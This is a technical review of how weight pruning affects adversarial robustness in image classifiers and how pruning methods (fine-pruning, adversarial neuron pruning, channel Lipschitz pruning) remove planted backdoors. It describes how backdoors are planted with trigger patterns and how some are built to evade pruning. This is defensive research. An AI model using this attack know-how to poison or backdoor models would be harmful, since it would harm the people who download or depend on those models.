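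## Pruning weights and its effect on adversarial robustness

Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero, whereas capping or freezing leaves them in the network. It is usually done to reduce the network's size and the computation it needs. A well-trained network can often lose more than 90% of its connections without becoming less accurate on clean images. The effect on adversarial images is more disputed. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) note that some experiments contradict one another.

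The results are easier to understand when grouped by how the network was trained before pruning. A network trained only on clean images has almost no adversarial robustness, so pruning would have to create it. An adversarially trained network already has some, and the usual aim is to keep it while removing most of the weights.

### Choosing what to remove

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Another removes whole kernels, for example those with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Removing kernels leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any computer, while removing individual weights saves much time only on special hardware. But removing individual weights usually does less damage, as Cheney and colleagues found on AlexNet. A more elaborate approach learns an importance score for each weight by gradient descent.

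Researchers can prune the same share of weights from every layer or let the share vary between layers. Most then retrain the network, updating the remaining weights while the removed ones stay at zero. They can do all the pruning at once or alternate between pruning and retraining, and the choice seems to make little difference.

The three-weight classifier (2, −1, 0.5) shows how pruning can affect an attack. For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that flips an answer is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose "yes" is correct for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and "no" is correct for (0, 2, 1).

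| Weights | Smallest ε for (1, 1, 1) | Smallest ε for (1, 1, −1) | Smallest ε for (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 removed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −1 removed | 1.00 | 0.60 | already wrong |

Pruning by size would remove the weight 0.5 first, making the answer on (1, 1, 1) easier to flip and the other two harder. Removing a weight takes away one of the routes by which an attacker can change the score, but also whatever the weight contributed to the right answer. On (1, 1, 1), the weight 0.5 supplies a third of the score but only a seventh of the total absolute weight, so removing it reduces the score by a larger proportion than it reduces the attacker's influence. On (1, 1, −1), the weight counts against the right answer, so removing it both strengthens that answer and reduces the attacker's influence.

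Removing the weight −1 more than doubles the safe distance on the first two inputs but makes the classifier misclassify the third. A pruning rule therefore has to be tested on many inputs for both clean accuracy and robustness.

### The theoretical case for sparse networks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, worked out the average effect for linear classifiers. They assumed two equally common classes and the same clean accuracy t on both. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified input of each class. Then

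average ℓ2 distance to a wrong answer = (t/2) × w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

accuracy under FGSM ≤ (t/2) × w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Inputs that are already misclassified count as zero in the average distance.

Removing small weights reduces ‖w‖₁ much more than ‖w‖₂. In the three-weight classifier, removing 0.5 lowers ‖w‖₁ from 3.5 to 3 (14%) but ‖w‖₂ only from 2.29 to 2.24 (2%). Pruning should therefore help a linear classifier more against ℓ∞ attacks than against ℓ2 attacks. Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Accuracy under FGSM tended to rise with pruning, while the average ℓ2 distance fell slightly after the first round, from 2.0103 to 2.0009. However, the FGSM formula gives only an upper limit on accuracy, so raising that limit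 does not guarantee higher accuracy.

For deep networks, they started from the familiar guarantee that no attack shorter than M/L can succeed, where M is the correct class's lead and L limits how fast that lead can change with the input. They then proved that if each weight is removed independently at random, the expected value of L is at most

c × (1 − η)

where c depends on the sizes of the weights and η rises with the share removed from any layer. A sparser network thus has a lower limit on L.

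The theorem supports the argument only weakly, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments. In the proof, η is a lower limit on the probability that every neuron in the last hidden layer is switched off, in which case the network gives the same output for every nearby input. If a neuron has 100 active inputs and loses 90% of its weights at random, the chance that it loses all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The chance that ten such neurons all do is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Pruning therefore hardly changes the limit on L until the network is close to useless. The theorem also covers only L, although pruning can shrink the lead M too, and it assumes that weights are removed at random instead of smallest first.

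### Pruning networks trained on clean images

Guo and colleagues pruned small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks. In each round they removed a third of the remaining weights, smallest first, and retrained on clean images. They used four attacks:

- FGSM
- a version of FGSM with a random first step
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest wrong answer
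- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change by numerical optimisation

Moderate pruning increased robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, but further pruning sharply reduced it. Robustness sometimes fell before clean accuracy did, so someone who checks only clean accuracy can prune too far without noticing. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks that were already available online.

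| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 distance under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, original | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, original | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning LeNet-300-100 raised its accuracy under FGSM by almost 12 percentage points but reduced the size of the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification by a fifth. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the pruned network look clearly more robust.

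Sparse activations followed a similar pattern. When a training penalty raised the share of inactive neurons feeding LeNet-300-100's last layer from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, but accuracy fell to 21.0% when the share reached 95%.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, made the stronger claim that pruning with clean images alone can serve as a defence. They removed a small share of the kernels, about 10% in ResNet-56, and retrained the network for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images. They tested it with FGSM at 8/255, a black square over the middle of the image, and ordinary distortions such as blur, but not with a multi-step attack.

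Pruning raised accuracy under FGSM from 21.60% to 25.28% for ResNet-56 and from 24.21% to 24.84% for MobileNetV2, but lowered it by 2.21 points for VGG-16. The choice of which kernels to prune had little effect, as five ranking rules gave ResNet-56 gains of 3.0 to 4.3 points. Training a network of the pruned shape from scratch, for as long as the original, gave a gain of 3.64 points. The improvement on ResNet-56 therefore seems to come from having a slightly smaller network rather than from finding and removing harmful kernels.

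Jordao and Pedrini also removed one kernel at a time without retraining, much as Pravin and colleagues did in their fragility test. Removing a kernel raised accuracy under FGSM for about 80% of the kernels if clean accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one percentage point, and for 8% if no loss was allowed. These shares count any increase, however small, and removing a single kernel is unlikely to change accuracy much.

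Their results also show that reusing adversarial images can make a network look more robust than it is. When they attacked either the original or the pruned ResNet-56 with images computed from the other, accuracy was 33% to 34%. Images computed from the pruned network itself lowered its accuracy to 25.28%.

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets of five widths on clean CIFAR-10 images, from a sixteenth of ResNet-18's width to the full width. Under PGD at 8/255, a stronger attack than FGSM, all five had 0.00% robust accuracy. Simpler convolutional networks of five widths scored between 0.01% and 0.93%. These networks were small from the start rather than pruned, but the results make it unlikely that having fewer weights protects an ordinary network at the standard attack size. Guo and colleagues' ℓ2 results are better evidence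 than the FGSM scores, since they include a strong iterative attack. They support the claim that pruning somewhat increases the perturbation needed to cause a wrong answer.

### Dropping activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) changes the signals and leaves the weights alone. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed it for networks that have already finished training. Each time the network processes an image, SAP does the following in every layer:

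1. Give each activation a probability equal to its absolute value divided by the layer's total.
2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, putting each one back after it is drawn.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each surviving activation by its chance of surviving, so that its average value stays the same.

Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3 and 1, and r is 3. The sampling probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chances of surviving are 0.94, 0.66 and 0.27. If the smallest activation survives, SAP raises it from 1 to about 3.7. SAP averages the predictions from many such random passes to get the final prediction.

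The idea came from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy can often do better by acting at random. Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP mainly against FGSM, using a gradient averaged over random passes, and also against one iterative attack. SAP appeared to help, while ordinary dropout, which ignores the size of the activations, gave little benefit.

Athalye and colleagues reported accuracies of 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 for SAP on CIFAR-10, but they had attacked a faulty implementation of the defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by a designer of SAP and one of its attackers, explains that the implementation left out the averaging over random passes. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the attackers then doubled r, which made the network less random and easier to attack.

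Even after 10,000 steps, the original attack made the correct version give a chosen wrong answer on fewer than half of the images. But adversarial images computed from the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, a sign of gradient masking.

Dhillon and Carlini therefore combined the two in an attack that ran each image through SAP but computed the gradient as if no activations had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031. The original conclusion was correct even though the experiment was flawed, and the researchers found the mistake only because both groups had published their code.

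### Pruning during and after adversarial training

An adversarially trained network is harder to prune than an ordinary one because fewer of its weights are close to zero. Ye and colleagues found that pruning an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without retraining almost always reduced its accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, on both clean and attacked images.

Their own method prunes during adversarial training, using an optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of the weights, one free to take any value and one that must be sparse:

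1. Train the free copy on PGD images, with a penalty for differing from the sparse copy.
2. Make a new sparse copy by keeping the largest weights, or the kernels with the largest weights, and setting the rest to zero.
3. Record how far the copies still differ, and use this record to pull them together in the next round.

If the three-weight classifier is allowed to keep two weights, the sparse copy starts as (2, −1, 0). The penalty then pulls the third weight towards zero while training adjusts the other two to compensate. By the time the method permanently removes the third weight, the network barely depends on it.

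Ye and colleagues compared this with adversarial training of a network that was small from the start. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The pruned networks started as full-width ResNet-18s and had whole kernels removed.

| Final width | Small from the start | Pruned during adversarial training | Pruned afterwards, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% | 60.26% / 36.18% |
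| 1/8 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% | 69.47% / 42.14% |
| 1/4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% | 78.59% / 46.17% |
| 1/2 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% | 80.79% / 46.40% |
| Full | 82.71% / 49.31% | – | – |

At every width, pruning during training gave higher robust accuracy than training a small network from the start, but by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. No pruned network matched the full one. These figures come from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the test images, which may slightly inflate the results in every column.

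On MNIST, the difference was much larger. After adversarial training, the smallest network scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, which is what a network gets by labeling every digit a 1. Pruning a network eight times as wide down to the same size gave 97.31% on clean images and 92.16% on attacked ones. This suggests that a network of that size can be robust but that adversarial training from scratch rarely finds the right weights, although Ye and colleagues concluded that the small network lacks the capacity for robustness. They tried seven ways of choosing the starting weights and three training algorithms, and 19 of the 21 combinations ended at 11.35%. The best averaged 70.47% on attacked images.

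The starting weights alone did not explain the advantage of pruning either. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a small one that can train successfully by itself if it keeps its original starting weights. When Ye and colleagues gave small MNIST networks starting weights inherited from larger ones, most of the smallest still failed to learn. In this setting, extra weights seem to help during training even if most are unnecessary afterwards.

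Rakin, He and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Sparse Regularization*, reported that pruning could accompany a large gain in robustness. During adversarial training, they added random noise to the weights, with a strength that the network learned for each channel, and penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights almost to zero. They then removed all weights with magnitudes below a threshold, without retraining. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

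| Training | Before pruning | After removing about 85% of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.31% | 31.00% |
| With weight noise | 47.85% | 22.54% |
| With the penalty | 46.94% | 46.80% |
| With both | 52.94% | 53.03% |

Training with both additions raised robust accuracy by almost nine points over plain adversarial training, but nearly all of that gain came before pruning. The penalty made pruning harmless, and pruning changed robust accuracy by a tenth of a point.

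For a VGG-16 with half its weights removed, accuracy under PGD was 47.70% with the noise on during the test and 41.61% with it off, compared with 37.57% for plain adversarial training. About six points of the ten-point gain therefore came from randomness at test time, which can make gradients unreliable in the same way as SAP.

Rakin and colleagues also used FGSM, adversarial images from other networks, and a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. In a test on 200 images, the new method reduced the black-box attack's success rate from 68.5% to 56.0%. Images from other networks were equally effective with and without the method. Rakin and colleagues described no attack that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, so the true gain may be closer to the four points that remained without the noise.

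### Learning which weights to keep

Pruning by size ignores what the weights do under attack. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the loss on attacked images decide which weights to remove:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one an importance score.
3. Run attacked images through the network using only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value.
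4. Use the gradient to update all the scores, including those of the weights left out, so that a weight can return if its score grows.
5. After many updates, remove the weights with the lowest scores for good, and retrain the others adversarially.

Each weight's initial score is proportional to the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer. For the three-weight classifier, these scores are in the ratio 1 : −0.5 : 0.25. The method therefore starts with the same ranking as pruning by size and then corrects it. This starting point mattered a lot. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The full network scored 51.9%.

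| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Pruning by size | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned scores, best random start | 45.2% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Learned scores, start based on weights | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

The choice of which weights to keep matters more when only a few can remain. When the learned scores started from random values, they did worse than pruning by size, except when 99% of the weights were removed. With the better start, HYDRA beat pruning by size by about two points at 90% and over seven at 99%. In a separate comparison with the same training, it beat Ye and colleagues' kind of method by 0.7 points at 90% and 3.8 at 99%.

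Sehwag and colleagues also searched for masks in networks that were not robust, without changing any weights afterwards, and found robust smaller networks inside them. The search was a form of robust training in which the only adjustable choice was whether to keep or remove each weight, and it used a robust loss to choose among an enormous number of possible subsets. The result therefore doesn't mean that ordinary pruning uncovers hidden robustness.

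*Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) applies a similar idea to a network's internal features. It uses a measure of feature vulnerability much like Zhang and colleagues' neuron sensitivity. During adversarial training, the method penalizes this vulnerability and learns which features to remove. The remaining weights can adapt as it removes features, unlike in Suri and Evans's unsuccessful attempt to remove sensitive neurons from an already trained network.

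### Certified robustness after pruning

Pruning can also make robustness easier to prove. Many proofs track the range of each neuron's sum as the input changes, much as Weng and colleagues' bounds do for weight changes. If the range includes zero, the neuron is called unstable, and the proof needs either an approximation or a separate calculation for each side of zero. Otherwise the calculation stays exact.

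Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1, 0.5), its sum on a certain image is 0.32, and each input can change by up to 0.1. The sum can then change by up to 0.35, so it lies between −0.03 and 0.67 and the neuron is unstable. If the third input is zero on this image, removing the weight 0.5 leaves the sum at 0.32 but reduces the maximum change to 0.3. The sum then lies between 0.02 and 0.62, and the neuron is stable.

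Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, using a method that keeps splitting unstable neurons into separate cases until it finds a proof of robustness or runs out of time. On CIFAR-10, pruning raised the share of images proven robust by up to 8.2% for networks with standard training and up to 24.5% for adversarially trained ones. They also designed a pruning rule to reduce the number of unstable neurons, and it did better than existing rules.

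Pruning may raise certified accuracy simply by letting the verification method finish in time, without making the network harder to attack, since an image without a proof may already have been safe. That is still useful to somebody who needs a guarantee. Sehwag and colleagues could prove nothing about some adversarially trained networks, but inside them they found smaller networks with certified accuracy close to the best then known.

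### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Pruning methods that try to make a network both small and robust are hard to compare from their original papers, because researchers used different networks, attacks and amounts of pruning. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 papers and identified 26 such methods. Fifteen prune after training, six before the main training and five during it. Nearly all rely on adversarial training. Only nine of the 26 had been tested with AutoAttack, although some of the others were older than AutoAttack.

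Piras and colleagues then ran the pruning methods with usable code on the same networks and tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after removing scattered weights. It uses the benchmark's method names, and RADMM is Ye and colleagues' method. The full-network column applies only to methods that start from a trained network.

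| Method | When it prunes | Full network, robust | 90% removed, robust | 95% removed, robust | 99% removed, robust | 99% removed, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | After | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% | 83.11% |
| FlyingBird | During | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% | 75.40% |
| HYDRA | After | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% | 72.21% |
| RADMM | After | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% | 71.17% |
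| RobustBird | Before | – | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% | 69.36% |
| TwinRep | During | – | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% | 64.97% |
| Li20 | Before | – | 41.31% | 39.29% | 31.37% | 59.42% |
| MAD | After | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% | 58.90% |
| PwoA | After | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% | 76.33% |
| RST | Before | – | 14.31% | 16.76% | 15.16% | 48.90% |

Every network in the table with a known parent is less robust than that parent. HARP's network loses about four points when 90% of its weights are removed, but its score hardly changes as pruning increases to 99%. The benchmark's only exception on CIFAR-10 is a VGG-16, whose score rose from 42.78% to 43.81% when HYDRA pruned 90% of its weights.

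On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, some networks became more robust after pruning. A ResNet-18's accuracy under attack rose from 42.08% to 46.80% after HARP removed three quarters of its weights in whole kernels. Retraining gives the pruned network extra adversarial training, and the benchmark has no unpruned network with the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from pruning.

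Unlike the other methods, RST never trains the weights. It only searches random weights for a robust subset, so its low scores suggest that choosing weights cannot replace training them. However, Piras and colleagues' version of RST scored about 15 points below the original results on CIFAR-10, and their version of MAD scored about five points below, so the table may understate how well both methods perform.

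HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to stay above 40% with 99% of the weights removed, on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Piras and colleagues attribute their success to choosing a separate pruning rate for each layer. This fits the earlier evidence that layers differ greatly in how many weights they can lose. Removing 99% of the weights from every layer prunes the sensitive layers as heavily as those that can lose more.

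To test the explanation, they combined pruning by size with LAMP, a rule for setting each layer's pruning rate that takes little compute. LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all weights of larger magnitude in its layer, then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. For weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the scores are 4/4 = 1, 1/5 = 0.2 and 0.25/5.25 ≈ 0.05. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so the rule doesn't empty a layer while lower scores remain elsewhere.

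| Network and share removed | By size, same rate in every layer | By size, with LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69% | 42.19% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04% | 36.98% |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54% | 40.12% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52% | 33.07% |

At 99% sparsity, the simple combination beat five of the ten specialised methods on ResNet-18 and came within two points of HYDRA. Few of the original papers had compared their scoring rules with pruning by weight size, and part of the apparent benefit of these rules may be achievable by better choosing how much to prune from each layer.

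The tests also showed how far the original evaluations had overstated robustness. Where the original papers had used only PGD on a comparable network, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. For example, TwinRep's ResNet-18 at 90% removal scored 49.30% under PGD but 42.93% under AutoAttack. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between the better methods.

Removing whole kernels generally did more damage than removing scattered weights. With 90% of a ResNet-18 removed, HARP scored 41.59% when pruned by kernel and 45.40% when pruned by individual weight, and RADMM scored 37.30% and 43.68%. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.30% when pruned by kernel and 42.93% when pruned by individual weight. Its 44.30% was the best kernel-pruning score of the four methods tested.

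The ranking also depends on the size of the attack. Piras and colleagues used another attack to find the smallest successful change for each image, and compared HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA over a range of limits on the size of the change. HARP was the most robust under small changes, FlyingBird usually led only near 8/255, and HYDRA was best under larger ones. On ImageNet, they tested only HARP and HYDRA, with a ResNet-50. With 90% of the weights removed, robust accuracy was 23.35% for HARP and 21.36% for HYDRA. With 99% removed, it was 12.56% for HARP and 10.37% for HYDRA.

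## Pruning weight-sensitive neurons to remove backdoors

Pruning has had more success against backdoors than against ordinary adversarial inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, usually during training, so that the network produces the output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In BadNets, an early backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a small checkerboard into the corner of some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, such as "airplane". The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but labels almost any image with the checkerboard as "airplane".

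To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished weights, but can then choose almost any trigger, even a pair of sunglasses. An ordinary adversarial attack doesn't require changing the model, but the attacker usually has to find a new change for each image. Backdoors mainly threaten people who download a network or pay others to train one. Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate, usually the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the class the attacker chose.

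Pruning may work better against backdoors than against ordinary adversarial attacks because the network doesn't need a backdoor to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns behind many ordinary attacks do help with that classification, so suppressing them lowers accuracy. If a backdoor sits in a few neurons, a defender can delete them with little loss of accuracy, but must first find them without knowing the trigger.

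### Removing dormant neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean examples through a backdoored network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and removed the least active first. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4%. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic sign detector.

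An attacker who expects this defence can train the backdoor into the neurons that clean inputs use. Against such an attack on the face recogniser, pruning disabled the backdoor only once clean accuracy was below 23%. Liu and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because a dormant ReLU neuron has zero gradient, so training leaves its weights unchanged. If the backdoor shares active neurons with the main task, fine-tuning can change their weights.

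| Network and backdoor | Success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, designed to survive pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, designed to survive pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign backdoor is harder to defeat because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

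### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for sensitivity to weight changes instead of inactivity. Both had worked on adversarial weight perturbation, and they used a similar attack on the weights to find the neurons to remove. The attack multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and looks for the values that do the most harm on clean images:

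maximum over δ and ξ of L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, each between −ε and ε. When Wu and Wang perturbed ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way, the backdoored networks made more errors than a normal one at the same ε. Most of the errors went to the attacker's class, although none of the images contained the trigger. Relabelling had made that class larger than the others in the BadNets training set, so Wu and Wang also trained a normal network on data with the same imbalance. It tolerated the perturbation about as well as the first normal network.

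For example, suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2 on a clean image and its bias is −2.2. The sum is −0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero. The trigger adds 3 to the sum and raises the output to 2.8. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The neuron then activates on the clean image with an output of 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48, about half of what the trigger produced before the perturbation.

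Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) learns which neurons to remove:

1. Give each neuron a mask value m, starting at 1, that multiplies its incoming weights.
2. Take a batch of clean images and use one gradient step to find a harmful δ and ξ for every neuron.
3. Adjust the mask values, keeping them between 0 and 1, to reduce α × L(mw, b) + (1 − α) × L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b).
4. Repeat the second and third steps 2,000 times.
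5. Set the weights of every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 to zero, and return the other neurons to their original weights.

The first loss keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the weight perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. In the example, a mask value of 0 leaves a sum of 0.4 × 2 − 1.32 = −0.52 under the same perturbation, so the neuron stays inactive. In networks with batch normalisation, the method perturbs and masks the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead, because the normalisation could cancel changes to the preceding weights.

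A backdoor neuron of this kind would count as non-fragile under Pravin and colleagues' definition because removing it does not reduce clean accuracy, yet a moderate change to its weights does a lot of harm. ANP looks for this combination, which a removal test on clean images cannot detect.

The method needs few clean images because it learns one value per neuron, and ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights. The table gives averages over five runs with 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

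| Backdoor | Success before | Success after fine-pruning | Success after ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Noise pattern blended into the image | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% | 94.82% | 93.44% |
| Different trigger for each image, one target class | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% | 93.89% | 92.62% |
| Different trigger for each image, each class to the next | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% | 94.10% | 92.79% |
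| Checkerboards, correct training labels | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% | 93.78% | 92.67% |
| Faint stripes, correct training labels | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 93.64% | 93.40% |

With 5,000 clean images, ANP lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 50, it still kept the average success rate of every backdoor below 6%, but clean accuracy fell to between 85.7% and 89.5%.

Wu and Wang also learned the masks without perturbing the weights, a kind of control that the weight-filtering experiments lacked. No mask value came close to zero, and the backdoor survived mask training. Removing more than 5% of the neurons, starting with those with the lowest mask values, disabled the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy considerably. The perturbation therefore helped separate backdoor neurons from useful ones.

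In a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, removing two neurons reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.99% to 0.43%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.34% to 99.04%. This is good evidence that a simple backdoor can depend on very few neurons.

A stronger search for harmful weight changes can make pruning less effective. At ε = 0.4, the blended backdoor's success rate after pruning was 0.46% with one gradient step and 31.34% with ten. Wu and Wang attribute this to the stronger perturbation making too many neurons sensitive. They recommend choosing the settings on a known backdoor and reusing them, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate.

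### Channel Lipschitz pruning

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, removed the need for clean images altogether. They reasoned that a small trigger can change the network's answer only if some channels amplify it strongly. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in the image. Channels in the same layer share the same earlier layers, so the method compares only σ, the largest singular value of each channel's own weights, with the batch normalisation scale included. It removes a channel if

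σ > mean of σ in the layer + u × standard deviation of σ in the layer

where u is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. Unlike the singular-value cap in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, this rule deletes the channels with unusually high gain and leaves the rest unchanged. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, channel Lipschitz pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average attack success from 97.47% to 1.89%. ANP left average success rates of 18.23% on CIFAR-10 and 17.62% on Tiny ImageNet, and fine-pruning left 39.29% and 47.21%. Most of ANP's CIFAR-10 average came from a backdoor that makes the network label each class as the next one, which still succeeded 86.22% of the time. Zheng and colleagues report identical figures,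 to two decimal places, for ANP and another method on three of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, so that comparison may contain a copying error.

The rule depends on backdoor channels being rare. Suppose one channel in a layer of 64 has a gain of 4 and the rest have a gain of 1. With u = 3, the threshold is about 2.2 and the method removes the strong channel. If eight channels have a gain of 4, they raise both the mean and the standard deviation, the threshold becomes about 4.4, and all eight survive. With these two levels of gain, the rule removes no channels once a tenth of them are strong.

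### Backdoors that pruning misses

Later tests covered more varied attacks. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied several defences to 12 existing backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also designed a backdoor that spreads over many neurons, and tested it with three shares of altered training images. The defence in the last row of the table fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead of pruning it.

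| Defence | Average success, 12 existing backdoors | Existing backdoors still above 60% | Success of the spread-out backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 56.3% | 7 | 91.0–99.7% |
| ANP | 15.8% | 1 | 84.0–94.0% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 22.7% | 2 | 86.8–87.9% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 5.4% | 0 | 76.9–80.1% |

ANP did well against most of the existing backdoors, which supports the link between weight sensitivity and backdoors. The last column shows that this link depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Even against the existing backdoors, fine-tuning worked better than any of the pruning methods, so deleting neurons may not be the best way to use weight sensitivity.

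Results on small images also carried over poorly to larger ones. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, channel Lipschitz pruning left six of eight existing backdoors with success rates above 60%. One of them, triggered by a slight warping of the image, still succeeded 99.78% of the time, compared with 2.12% on CIFAR-10. Results can also differ a lot between research groups on the same dataset. For BadNets in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images altered, Zheng and colleagues reported 6.42% success after channel Lipschitz pruning, while Xu and colleagues measured 49.02%.

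An attacker can also train the network to tolerate weight changes. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) does this with SAM, and the resulting backdoors generally survived the removal of last-layer filters better than conventional backdoors did. The tests used ordinary filter pruning rather than ANP, but reducing sensitivity to weight changes would presumably weaken ANP's signal too.

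Backdoors sometimes share neurons with normal behaviour even when the attacker did not intend this. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, and adds a trigger to training examples without changing their correct labels. Removing the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by four points did not reliably weaken the backdoor. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples.

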